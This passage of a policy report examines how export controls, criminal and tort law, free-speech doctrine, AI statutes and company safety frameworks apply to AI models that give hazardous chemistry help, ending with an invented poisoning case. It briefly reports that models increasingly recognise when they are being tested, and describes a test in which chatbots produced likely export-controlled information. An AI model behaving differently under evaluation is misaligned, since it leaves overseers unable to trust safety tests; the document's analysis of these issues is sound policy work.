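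These models were tiny by commercial standards, and medicine, with its own journals and exams, is easier to separate from other subjects than hazardous chemistry is. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026) says it is still an open question whether the findings on filtering carry over to biological models. They may not carry over neatly to chemistry either.

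Outsiders know little about how commercial developers filter training data. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, one of the researchers on *Deep Ignorance*, complains that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about it. OpenAI is a partial exception, since it disclosed that it had filtered harmful content from its open-weight model's training data, with a focus on hazardous biosecurity knowledge.

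That model, gpt-oss-120b, still did well on tests of hazardous knowledge, so filtering had not left it ignorant of these subjects. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), it scored 73.3% on the WMDP chemistry questions, while three other open models scored between 64.6% and 76.5%. On the biology questions, where the filter should have had the most effect, it scored 86.3%, about the same as the best of the other three. There is no unfiltered version to compare it with, so the filter may have lowered both scores. The filter may also have removed more dangerous material than the test covers, since the questions leave out the most sensitive topics.

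A developer could make both a useful model and a safe one. Shilov and colleagues confine a subject to a removable set of weights, and they note that a single training run then produces two versions, one with the subject and one without it. The developer could give the full version to trusted users and release the other more widely. Shilov and colleagues tested the method on Spanish and on biology articles from Wikipedia, not on hazardous chemistry, and their models were too small for meaningful results on tests like WMDP.

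In chemistry, the most useful knowledge is also the hardest to remove. According to Kumar and colleagues, Chemma was trained on 1.28 million questions and answers about reactions. A developer could delete every one that names a scheduled substance and still have a model that can plan routes backwards from a finished molecule. That skill makes such a model valuable for designing medicines, and it applies whether or not the molecule is scheduled. To remove it, the developer would have to remove much of the model's knowledge of organic chemistry.

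## Do laws on exports, speech and assisting crime cover a model's answers?

Developers choose most of these safeguards, but laws that never mention AI could still make some answers unlawful. Export rules cover technical information, criminal law covers people who help others commit crimes, and injured people can sue. These laws cover some of the knowledge that chemical lists leave out. But most of these laws depend on what somebody knew or intended, and a company whose model answers millions of strangers usually knows little about any one of them.

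### Technical information as an export

In the United States, an engineer who emails a controlled drawing to a factory abroad has exported it. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces, define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The State Department enforces the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which set similar rules for weapons. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can also count as an export to that person's home country, called a deemed export. Britain controls transfers of technology by any means, but according to the government's guidance *Exporting military or dual-use technology*, its rules generally depend on where the information goes, not on the recipient's nationality.

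These rules cover information according to the product it helps make, so they can cover a route that uses only unrestricted ingredients. Instructions for making a controlled chemical, T, from two unlisted ones, D and E, are still information about producing T. Advice on filtering crystals is less specific, since chemists use it for thousands of harmless products. According to a Stanford University guide, ITAR's definition of technical data excludes scientific principles commonly taught in schools and universities.

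The export-control definitions do not distinguish between information from a person and information from a machine, so Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that they already cover some model answers. It describes a test in which the Law Reform Institute and an ITAR specialist put plain questions to models from four leading American developers. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category of military equipment. The testers did not disclose the categories, so the result may not involve chemistry, and nobody built anything to check whether the answers were right.

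It is less obvious who the exporter would be. The person abroad who types the question is the recipient. Just Security considers the company that develops and runs a hosted model the most defensible candidate for exporter, because it decides who gets access and which safeguards apply. Civil penalties for export violations do not require proof of intent, so the company could be liable even if a user had tricked its model. But when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no company sends the answer.

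### When is a combination of published facts published?

Export controls have a large exception for public information. Under the current Commerce rule, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the regulations don't cover technology that has been made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for example in an open library or on a public website. A model that repeats a textbook procedure is probably repeating exempt information, and open weights on a public website seem to be exempt too.

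A model that plans a route is a harder case. Suppose an old paper explains how to make B from A, and a patent explains how to make T from B. A model asked for a route to T joins the two. Each step is public, but perhaps nobody has published the whole route. The rule does not address this situation. A company could argue that every piece is exempt, so nothing remains to control. The government could answer that the exemption applies only to technology someone has made public, and nobody had made this route public.

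Just Security sides with the second reading, arguing that models can turn scattered facts into guidance that no single source contains. It adds that an answer is not a publication either, because only one user receives it. The argument is convincing for a long route that took real planning, but weaker for two steps that any chemist would have joined. A human consultant who writes a plan from library research raises the same question, but can pay a lawyer to classify the plan before sending it. A model would have to classify each answer in seconds, without reliable information about who the user is, where they are or whether the same combination is already in print.

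The exemption depends on the size of the audience, regardless of the danger. As an exception, the Commerce Department still controls certain computer files that a machine tool can use directly to produce a gun or its frame, even after someone posts them online. The rule has no similar exception for chemical synthesis.

Official statements from 2025 and 2026 address related issues but do not answer the question. Just Security found no authoritative guidance on outputs from either department. In May 2025, BIS (2025) warned that some dealings in advanced chips may need a licence if a company knows that someone will use an AI model trained on them for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. That guidance covers the hardware used to train a model but does not address what the finished model may tell people.

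On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department went much further and ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The department was concerned about cyberattacks, not chemistry. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order was the first time the department had treated a model itself as controlled technology. BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had put remote use of software outside export control.

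Lawyers doubted that access to a model was an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sees neither the weights nor the source code, so it is a stretch to say that the company has released the model's technology to them. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes controlling access to a model from controlling particular answers, which could arguably count as technology themselves. Treating answers as the controlled technology avoids the problem over release, since the user plainly receives them. But the June letter named two models and identified no controlled answers.

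No court settled the matter. Commerce withdrew the controls after Anthropic added safeguards, according to Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records that a customer, Legion LegalTech, had sued but dropped its case once access returned. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January 2026 to give Commerce explicit power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the department lacked that power. In November, BIS issued a rule on remote access, but it deals with renting computing power, which is quite different from asking a chatbot a question. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes licences for data centres that rent advanced computing power to Chinese companies,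 among others.

The catch-all controls on unlisted goods can also apply to AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of an AI model that BIS suspects a buyer might use to develop a missile. Separate rules restrict what Americans may do anywhere in the world to support weapons programmes, including chemical ones. These powers are of little use against an anonymous user with a free account.

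### Criminal laws on instructions

Criminal liability depends first on what the accused knew or intended, a test that is easier to apply to a bomb maker's accomplice than to a software company. The table shows how four laws apply to a developer that runs a chatbot and to a person who uses it.

| Law | Conduct | Intent or knowledge required | Would a developer meet it? | Would a user meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
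| US: 18 U.S.C. 842(p) | Teaching or distributing information on making or using explosives or weapons of mass destruction | Intent that the information serve a federal crime of violence, or knowledge that the recipient plans one | Rarely, unless staff know of a particular user's plan | Not just by asking, but possibly by passing the answer on |
| US: 18 U.S.C. 229 | Making, acquiring, holding or using a chemical weapon, or assisting someone to do so | Knowledge | Rarely, for the same reason | Yes, if they knowingly obtain or make chemicals for a prohibited purpose |
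| UK: Terrorism Act 2000, section 58 | Recording, possessing or viewing online information likely to be useful to a terrorist | Awareness of what the information is. No terrorist aim is necessary | Unlikely | Quite possibly, unless they have a reasonable excuse |
| EU: Directive 2017/541, articles 7 and 8 | Giving or receiving instruction on weapons or hazardous substances | A terrorist purpose. The instructor must also know that the skills are meant for it | Ordinarily no | Yes, if they are learning for a terrorist purpose |

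Section 842(p) comes closest to addressing the problem explicitly. Its definition of a weapon of mass destruction includes weapons that use toxic chemicals or their precursors, whether or not those chemicals are on a schedule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), the offender must either intend the information to be used for a crime or know that the recipient intends to use it for one. A shorter version of the report adds that a court might extend the ban to advice on where to get ingredients. If not, prosecutors could probably treat that advice as conspiracy or aiding and abetting.

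A model has no legal personality, so prosecutors would have to show what people at the company knew. Suppose a user types that they want to poison a neighbour, and the model explains how. If no employee has seen the conversation, it would be hard to prove that the company knew. The case becomes much stronger if a reviewer reads the conversation the next morning but leaves the account open, and the model goes on helping. OpenAI therefore had a legal as well as a practical reason to suspend the accounts in the ChatGPT cases.

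American courts can treat deliberate blindness to a highly probable fact as knowledge, so a company cannot rely on refusing to look as a defense. However, knowing in general that some customers are dangerous is usually not enough to make a company liable. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case, the Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for aiding a terrorist attack merely because they knew that Islamic State supporters used their services and had not done enough to remove them.

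Section 229 uses the Chemical Weapons Convention's broad definition, so it covers someone who buys D and E to make T and poison people. The ban on assisting is also broad, but it still requires knowledge, and *Bond* shows that courts may decline to apply the statute to purely local crimes.

The British offence is the only one of the four that could easily apply to a user who only seeks knowledge. It covers making a record of information, which includes saving a chatbot's answer, and Parliament extended it in 2019 to viewing material online. In *R v G* (2009), the House of Lords held that prosecutors must show the defendant knew what kind of information they had, but need not show a terrorist aim. The information must by its nature be of practical use to a terrorist, so a street map does not qualify. Academic research and journalism count as reasonable excuses, but a chemistry student with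 detailed instructions for a nerve agent would still have to explain why they had them.

Section 54 of the same Act contains another British offence, which fits developers better. It covers anyone who provides instruction in making chemical weapons, including by making that instruction generally available. A defendant can avoid conviction by showing that they acted wholly for a purpose other than assisting terrorism, and a company selling a general-purpose chatbot would have an obvious argument that it did.

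The European directive is narrower because both teacher and pupil need a terrorist purpose. A man who wants to kill his parents for their money does not have one in the directive's sense. Another EU law, Regulation 2021/784, lets authorities order online services to remove terrorist instructions within an hour. It applies to services that store material for their users and make it available to the public, a description that fits poorly when a chatbot answers a user in private.

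Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in 2026. According to WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026), he also wants new laws with criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes. His call for new laws suggests he may not be confident that existing law covers these companies.

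### How far free speech protects instructions

A legislature could drop the knowledge requirement and ban certain answers. In the United States, the main obstacle would then be the First Amendment, which protects much technical information, including some that is dangerous.

The nearest precedent, *United States v. Progressive* (1979), also involved someone who combined public facts. The journalist Howard Morland used unclassified sources and interviews to write an account of how a hydrogen bomb works for a magazine called *The Progressive*. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, and a federal judge blocked publication. The judge accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide but thought it might help a country build the bomb sooner. After a newspaper printed similar information, the government dropped the case, and the article appeared that November. No higher court reviewed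 the order, so it is weak authority. The case still shows that a judge may treat a new combination of public facts as dangerous, and that an injunction can do little once others have the information.

Courts are more willing to act against someone who intends to help a criminal. In 1993 a contract killer murdered three people in Maryland after consulting a manual called *Hit Man*, and their families sued the publisher. A federal appeals court ruled in *Rice v. Paladin* (1997) that the First Amendment did not bar the claim, and the publisher settled before trial. But for the purposes of the First Amendment argument, the publisher had conceded that it intended criminals to use the book and knew that they would. An AI company is unlikely to concede this about its chatbot.

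Section 842(p) takes a similar approach. In 1996 Congress asked the Department of Justice to assess how far the First Amendment protected bomb-making instructions, and three years later it passed the section. The law applies only to people who intend or know of a crime, so a chemistry textbook remains lawful even if a murderer owns a copy.

It is less clear whether a model's answer is speech at all. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that courts will probably protect text that a person creates with a model, because the person is using a tool to express something. They also note that the First Amendment protects listeners. The Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda, even though the foreign speaker may have had no First Amendment rights. On this view, a student who asks a model how aspirin works has a right to receive the answer, even if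 the model has no right to speak.

In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), the free-speech group FIRE describes AI as a pervasive tool for finding information and creating knowledge. The think tank AEI compares chatbots with video games, which the Supreme Court has held to be protected speech even though players help shape what happens.

The main argument against protecting a model's answers as speech is that nobody meant to say those words. The developer may never have imagined the answer, and the user may not have known what it would contain. Companies have speech rights because they consist of people, and Mark and Scher doubt that this reasoning extends to a model as an independent speaker. A working synthesis route can also look more like a component than an opinion. Courts have long struggled to draw this distinction for software. In *Bernstein*, a case about export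 licences for encryption code, judges gave weight to programmers' use of source code to communicate with each other. Mark and Scher therefore think that training algorithms might be protected, but that model weights, which no human reads as text, probably are not.

In May 2025, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, federal judge Anne Conway in Florida wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that a chatbot's output is speech. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, which quotes the phrase, criticises her analysis as cursory. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so the ruling never reached an appeals court.

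Whether model output is protected speech would matter most for rules based on substance. If it is protected, a law requiring companies to block every route to T would need a strong justification, because it would also block answers to toxicologists and historians. Mark and Scher say that the government can normally stop a publication in advance only if the threat is direct, immediate and irreparable, though they expect courts to accept a licensing system for models if it has proper procedures. A law against knowingly helping a poisoner would probably survive either way and is the easiest to defend, but it is also the law a developer is least likely to break.

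### Suing the developer

Civil claims do not require criminal intent. In a negligence case, the injured person must show that the company owed a duty of care and caused the harm by breaching it. A product liability claim depends instead on whether a product was defective, for example because of its design or a missing warning.

*Garcia* is the leading early decision on design. A mother whose teenage son had died by suicide sued the maker of the chatbot app he had used. Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that Judge Conway refused to dismiss her claims on free-speech grounds. The judge also treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. A missing age check is fairly easy to classify as a defect in the app, but a synthesis route is harder because the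 injury would come from the content. The victim's lawyers would probably argue that the defect was the failed safeguard.

In an early case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely accused him of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because he had not shown that the company was negligent. OpenAI had worked to reduce errors and warned users about them. A company that has tested its chemical safeguards could make a similar argument, although a court might expect more care where people could die.

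A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. The case was still under way in autumn 2026. OpenAI replied that it could not have known of the plan and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). She disputes the company's First Amendment defence (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A similar case over a chemical attack would raise the same questions about foresight and duty. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed a separate civil suit against OpenAI on 1 June 2026 and has since asked the court to stop the company's development work (WFSU News, *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development*, 2026).

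Section 230, a federal immunity, stops courts from treating website owners as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. It protects a forum whose members post recipes for poison. A chatbot composes its own answers, so its developer has a much weaker claim that someone else provided them, though it could try to argue that they came from the user's prompt or the training data. The courts in *Garcia* and *Walters* did not base their rulings on Section 230, so those rulings offer no guidance on that argument.

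Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that they are not responsible because an AI acted autonomously, but claimants must still prove the rest of their case. A Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would apply product liability to AI systems nationwide, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*.

The EU's revised product liability directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. But the directive's preamble says that information is not a product, and gives the content of e-books as an example. Courts will have to decide whether a dangerous answer is a fault in the software or information that it supplied.

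A poisoning victim would also have to prove that the model's answer made a difference, whichever claim they brought. The company could point to a textbook with the same procedure and argue that the attacker would have found it anyway. That defence would be strong if the model had repeated a well-known method, but much weaker if it had worked out an unpublished route.

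## What do AI laws and company policies require of developers?

The laws on exports, crime and injury mostly apply after a model has given a dangerous answer. Laws written for AI place duties on developers earlier, when they train and release a model. The European Union and California have such laws in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws concern help with chemical weapons in general, regardless of the chemical schedules, so they can cover a route that uses only unrestricted ingredients. However, they apply to few models, and the American ones mainly address very large-scale harm.

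The table compares the rules as of December 2026.

| Place | Models covered | How the rules define chemical risk | What the developer must do | Who enforces | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | General-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or designated individually | Enabling chemical attacks or accidents, with no minimum number of victims | Test the model, assess and reduce risks, secure it, report serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
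| California | Foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Expert-level help with a chemical weapon that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents | The state attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
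| New York, from 1 January 2027 | The same, if developed, deployed or operating in the state | The same | Much the same, with faster incident reports and a registration statement | A new office in the financial services department, and the attorney general | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, for large developers only |
| United States, federal | Models with advanced hacking abilities | Not defined | Nothing compulsory | Nobody | None |
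| United Kingdom | No special category | No definition specific to AI | Follow the existing law of each sector | Existing regulators | Depends on the sector |
| China | Generative AI services for the public | Illegal content and illegal use. Official guidance also names chemical weapons | File certain services, stop illegal content, report illegal use | The Cyberspace Administration and other ministries | Warnings, correction orders, suspension, and penalties under other laws |

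### The European Union's rules for the largest models

The AI Act has a category for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". According to the compliance site GPAI Safeguards, a model enters it if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations), or if the EU designates it. The amount of computation is a rough measure of a model's ability, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes a European Commission statement that gives lower barriers to chemical weapons as an example of systemic risk.

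Companies that make these models have four main duties, according to CSET's summary: to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. The Act leaves most of the detail to a code of practice. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the safety and security part, which lists four risks that companies must always analyse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation. The chemical risk is that a model could make it significantly easier for malicious people to develop, obtain or use a chemical weapon.

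The four duties apply whether or not a company signs the voluntary Code. A company that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies, and CSET expects signatories to have less paperwork and more legal certainty. Signatories must send the AI Office a report on each model before they put it on the market, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The report describes the model and explains how the company assessed and reduced its risks. Signatories also need a general safety framework. The Code requires a "high-level description" of the company's processes and measures, as quoted in a framework outline annotated by METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

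These duties began in August 2025, but the AI Office gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, and require a company to correct a problem, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million.

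An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The National Law Review notes that the rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable.

The amendment also made the AI Office solely responsible for supervising systems built by the same company as their underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). One regulator can therefore examine both ChatGPT and the model inside it. If a small firm built a chemistry tutor on another company's model, national authorities would normally supervise the tutor while the AI Office supervised the model.

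### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", which have trained, or started to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

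A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it tests for dangerous abilities, chooses safeguards and uses outside reviewers. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It may remove details to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it must describe and justify what it removed. It must also regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of any risks from its internal use of the models.

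SB 53 focuses on "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of several things, such as giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical weapon. The law doesn't define "chemical weapon". A court could use the Chemical Weapons Convention's broad definition, but SB 53 doesn't require it to.

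The bill excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" elsewhere. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists this exemption among the amendments that narrowed the bill. When a model combines public steps into a route that nobody has published, the exemption raises the same difficulty as export law's exemption for published information.

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and theft or alteration of model weights that results in death or injury. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Smaller frontier developers must make these reports too, but the penalty clause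 covers only large ones.

A large developer can also be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives some legal force to promises that used to be voluntary. The company still writes the framework and can change it, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

SB 53 protects employees who deal with critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general. This protection covers all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those below the computing threshold.

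New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill was too vague, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version, which is closer to California's law, on 27 March 2026. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, does not include the ban on releasing such models.

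The amended law uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and its exemption for public information. Developers must report a critical incident within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that one has occurred. Large developers must also register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay a share of the office's costs. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this office can write its own rules, so New York's requirements could grow without another vote in the legislature.

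### Federal policy and the threat to state laws

The federal government has no comparable law. President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary scheme for testing new models. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order says it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval before release.

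The scheme is also about hacking, not chemistry. The National Security Agency decides which models it covers by measuring their "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that gave expert advice on chemical weapons but was poor at breaking into computers would not be covered. The White House completed the scheme in August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). It had not published the details by September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

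A Commerce Department testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has worked with developers since before the order. CPO Magazine reports that it had voluntary agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence.

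The administration also wants to limit state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to the legal news site Mondaq. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the agencies have to persuade a court. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law, which concerns discrimination by algorithms rather than dangerous knowledge.

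Congress could override the state laws directly, which lawyers call pre-emption. The White House asked for this in March 2026, but the proposal had still not become law after the June order, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*. A bipartisan House draft would have overridden certain state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft in September that combined pre-emption with new federal duties.

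Both were only drafts, and neither suspended SB 53. If Congress overrode the state laws without adopting duties of its own, developers in the United States could lose their main AI-specific obligations on chemical weapons, except those that apply when they sell in Europe.

### Britain and China

Britain has relied on its existing regulators since a 2023 policy paper asked them to apply a common set of principles to AI. This works best when AI does a job that someone already regulates. The medicines regulator can examine a diagnostic tool, and the Health and Safety Executive can examine a chemical plant's control software. A chatbot's explanation of a synthesis route has no obvious regulator. Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, said in 2024 that a chatbot can count as a search service under the Act if it searches several websites. The chatbot's provider would then have duties about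 illegal content, but dangerous chemistry is often legal to publish.

The government's AI Security Institute has the relevant expertise. It tests leading models for chemical and biological risks, among others, and publishes research. But it is not a regulator. It depends on developers to give it access, and if it advises a company that a safeguard is weak, it has no power to order a fix.

China regulates generative AI mainly through rules on public services and content. Its interim measures, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China and have no computing threshold. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details with the authorities. If a provider discovers a user doing something illegal with the service, it must respond, for example by restricting or suspending the account, then keep the records and report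 to the authorities. This duty applies regardless of how many people, if any, are hurt.

A Chinese national standards committee published an *AI Safety Governance Framework* in 2024, which recommended keeping sensitive data on chemical weapons out of training sets. The 2025 version lists the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons as an AI risk. The framework is guidance, and China's binding measures do not set a test for how much chemical help a model may provide.

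### The companies' own thresholds

Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Most frameworks follow an if-then pattern, in which the company promises to add certain safeguards before releasing a model that reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. But tests often cannot establish whether a model has reached that level.

In 2025, three companies treated uncertainty about risk as a reason to add protections, though none had shown that its model would enable an attack. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter CBRN protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold. OpenAI did the same for biological and chemical risks with ChatGPT agent in July. In August, Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose test results had reached an early-warning level. Bengio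 and colleagues describe these releases as responses to biological risk, so the releases provide little separate evidence about chemistry.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The policy now has two thresholds, a lower one for help with known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for help with developing new ones. Anthropic applied both thresholds to Mythos 5.1.

OpenAI's thresholds are similar. In its April 2025 framework, a model reached "High" if it could give novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats, and "Critical" if it could help experts create highly dangerous new ones. OpenAI still applied the "High" safeguards to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. When Google DeepMind released Deep Think, its framework's test was whether a model could substantially increase a poorly resourced person's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. The company revised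 the framework in September 2025 but still focused on severe harm.

All these thresholds concern mass-casualty attacks. OpenAI's 2025 framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's chemical scenarios for Mythos Preview were on a similar scale. California's threshold, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, is much lower. A company may also block help with smaller poisonings, usually under its ordinary usage policy, but its most demanding tests and safeguards are not designed for them.

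### Where the duties stop

The computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to its knowledge of hazardous chemistry. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did far better than human experts on the WMDP chemistry questions, yet its training probably falls below the European computing threshold and is well below California's. OpenAI reported that training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which is about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations at the chip's maximum speed for the usual kind of training arithmetic.

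The thresholds also leave out companies that adapt other people's models. California adds together the computing power used for a model's original training and its later fine-tuning, but a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or plans to use, enough to meet the threshold. A firm that downloads a large model and uses a little computing power to teach it more chemistry would not normally qualify. The law also excludes specialised programs that only plan syntheses, because it covers models trained on broad data for general use.

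These limits are reasonable because a university group or a ten-person company could not easily run expert trials for every model. California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, but acknowledged that their models might become dangerous later. From January 2027, the state's technology department must review the definitions every year and recommend changes.

The duties are also mostly procedural. A company has to assess chemical risk, write down its reasoning and apply the safeguards it has chosen, but no law in the table limits how much chemical uplift a model may provide. A company whose experts disagreed as sharply as those who rated Mythos 5.1 could publish all their ratings, explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and release the model. In California, it would have met its duty to publish a risk assessment.

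Regulators would find it hard to demand more at present, because a legal limit on uplift would need a reliable way to measure it, and none exists for chemistry. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so even good tests can mislead. Requiring developers to follow a process at least gives regulators evidence and a written promise they can check. The EU goes further than the American states because its AI Office can test a model itself and order better safeguards if it disagrees with the company.

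Reports of real incidents could improve the tests, but few countries have a settled way to collect them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a study for the World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

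### A poisoning that injures three people

Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to make a poison from ingredients he can buy without a licence. The chatbot gives him a synthesis route that nobody has published, and he uses it to poison three colleagues, who become seriously ill but survive. Two weeks later, police find the conversation on his laptop and contact the developer, a large company whose model is above every computing threshold.

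If all this happened in California, SB 53 would not require the company to report it. Three serious injuries are far below the law's 50-casualty threshold for a catastrophic risk, and the 24-hour reporting rule covers only critical safety incidents. New York's law would not require a report in 2027 either, because it uses the same casualty threshold, so the 72-hour reporting period would never begin. The federal testing scheme does not require companies to report incidents. The man would still face prosecution, and his victims could sue the company under ordinary law.

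The company could still have broken SB 53 if its published framework promised to run a chemical weapons filter on every conversation and an engineer had switched the filter off for a month. The attorney general could then seek up to $1 million because the company had not followed its own framework, regardless of the number of victims. If the filter had been running as promised but missed the question, there would probably be no violation, even though the three victims would be just as ill.

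In the EU, the company would probably have to report the poisoning. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes serious harm to even one person's health. Under the Code, the company would have to report within 15 days of learning of the model's involvement, or within 10 if one of the colleagues had died. The AI Office could then demand records and order changes. It could fine the company for neglecting its duty to assess or reduce the risk, but not just because the poisoning happened.

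In Britain, the case would be mainly a police matter, and the developer would have no general duty to report it to an AI regulator. In China, a provider that discovered the man's conduct would have to take action against his account and report him, even if police had stopped him before anyone fell ill.

Changing the facts shows how much depends on the number of victims and on where the information came from:

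| Invented case | Report under California's law? | Report under the EU's rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Three people seriously injured, by an unpublished route | No | Probably yes |
| Sixty people seriously injured, by a method in a standard textbook | Probably not, because the information was already public | Probably yes |
| Sixty people seriously injured, by an unpublished route | Yes, if the model gave expert-level help and the risk was foreseeable | Probably yes |
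| A plan to poison hundreds, which police stop in time | No | Probably not, because nobody was harmed |

The last case may be the most useful to other developers, because they would learn of a failed safeguard before anyone was hurt. For example, ChatGPT gave some users detailed answers about poisons. No published account links those answers to an injury, so the conversations would not have met California's definition of a critical incident.

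A high casualty threshold keeps the reporting system manageable, since most of the conversations that filters flag are likely to be innocent. But a poisoning with three victims is uncommon and serious, and chemical attacks by individuals are more likely to be small than to injure more than 50 people. From January 2027, California's emergency services office must publish yearly summaries of the critical incidents it has reviewed. The poisoning of the three colleagues would probably not appear in these summaries unless the company chose to report it anyway.

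## What happens when the model, the user and the chemicals are in different countries?

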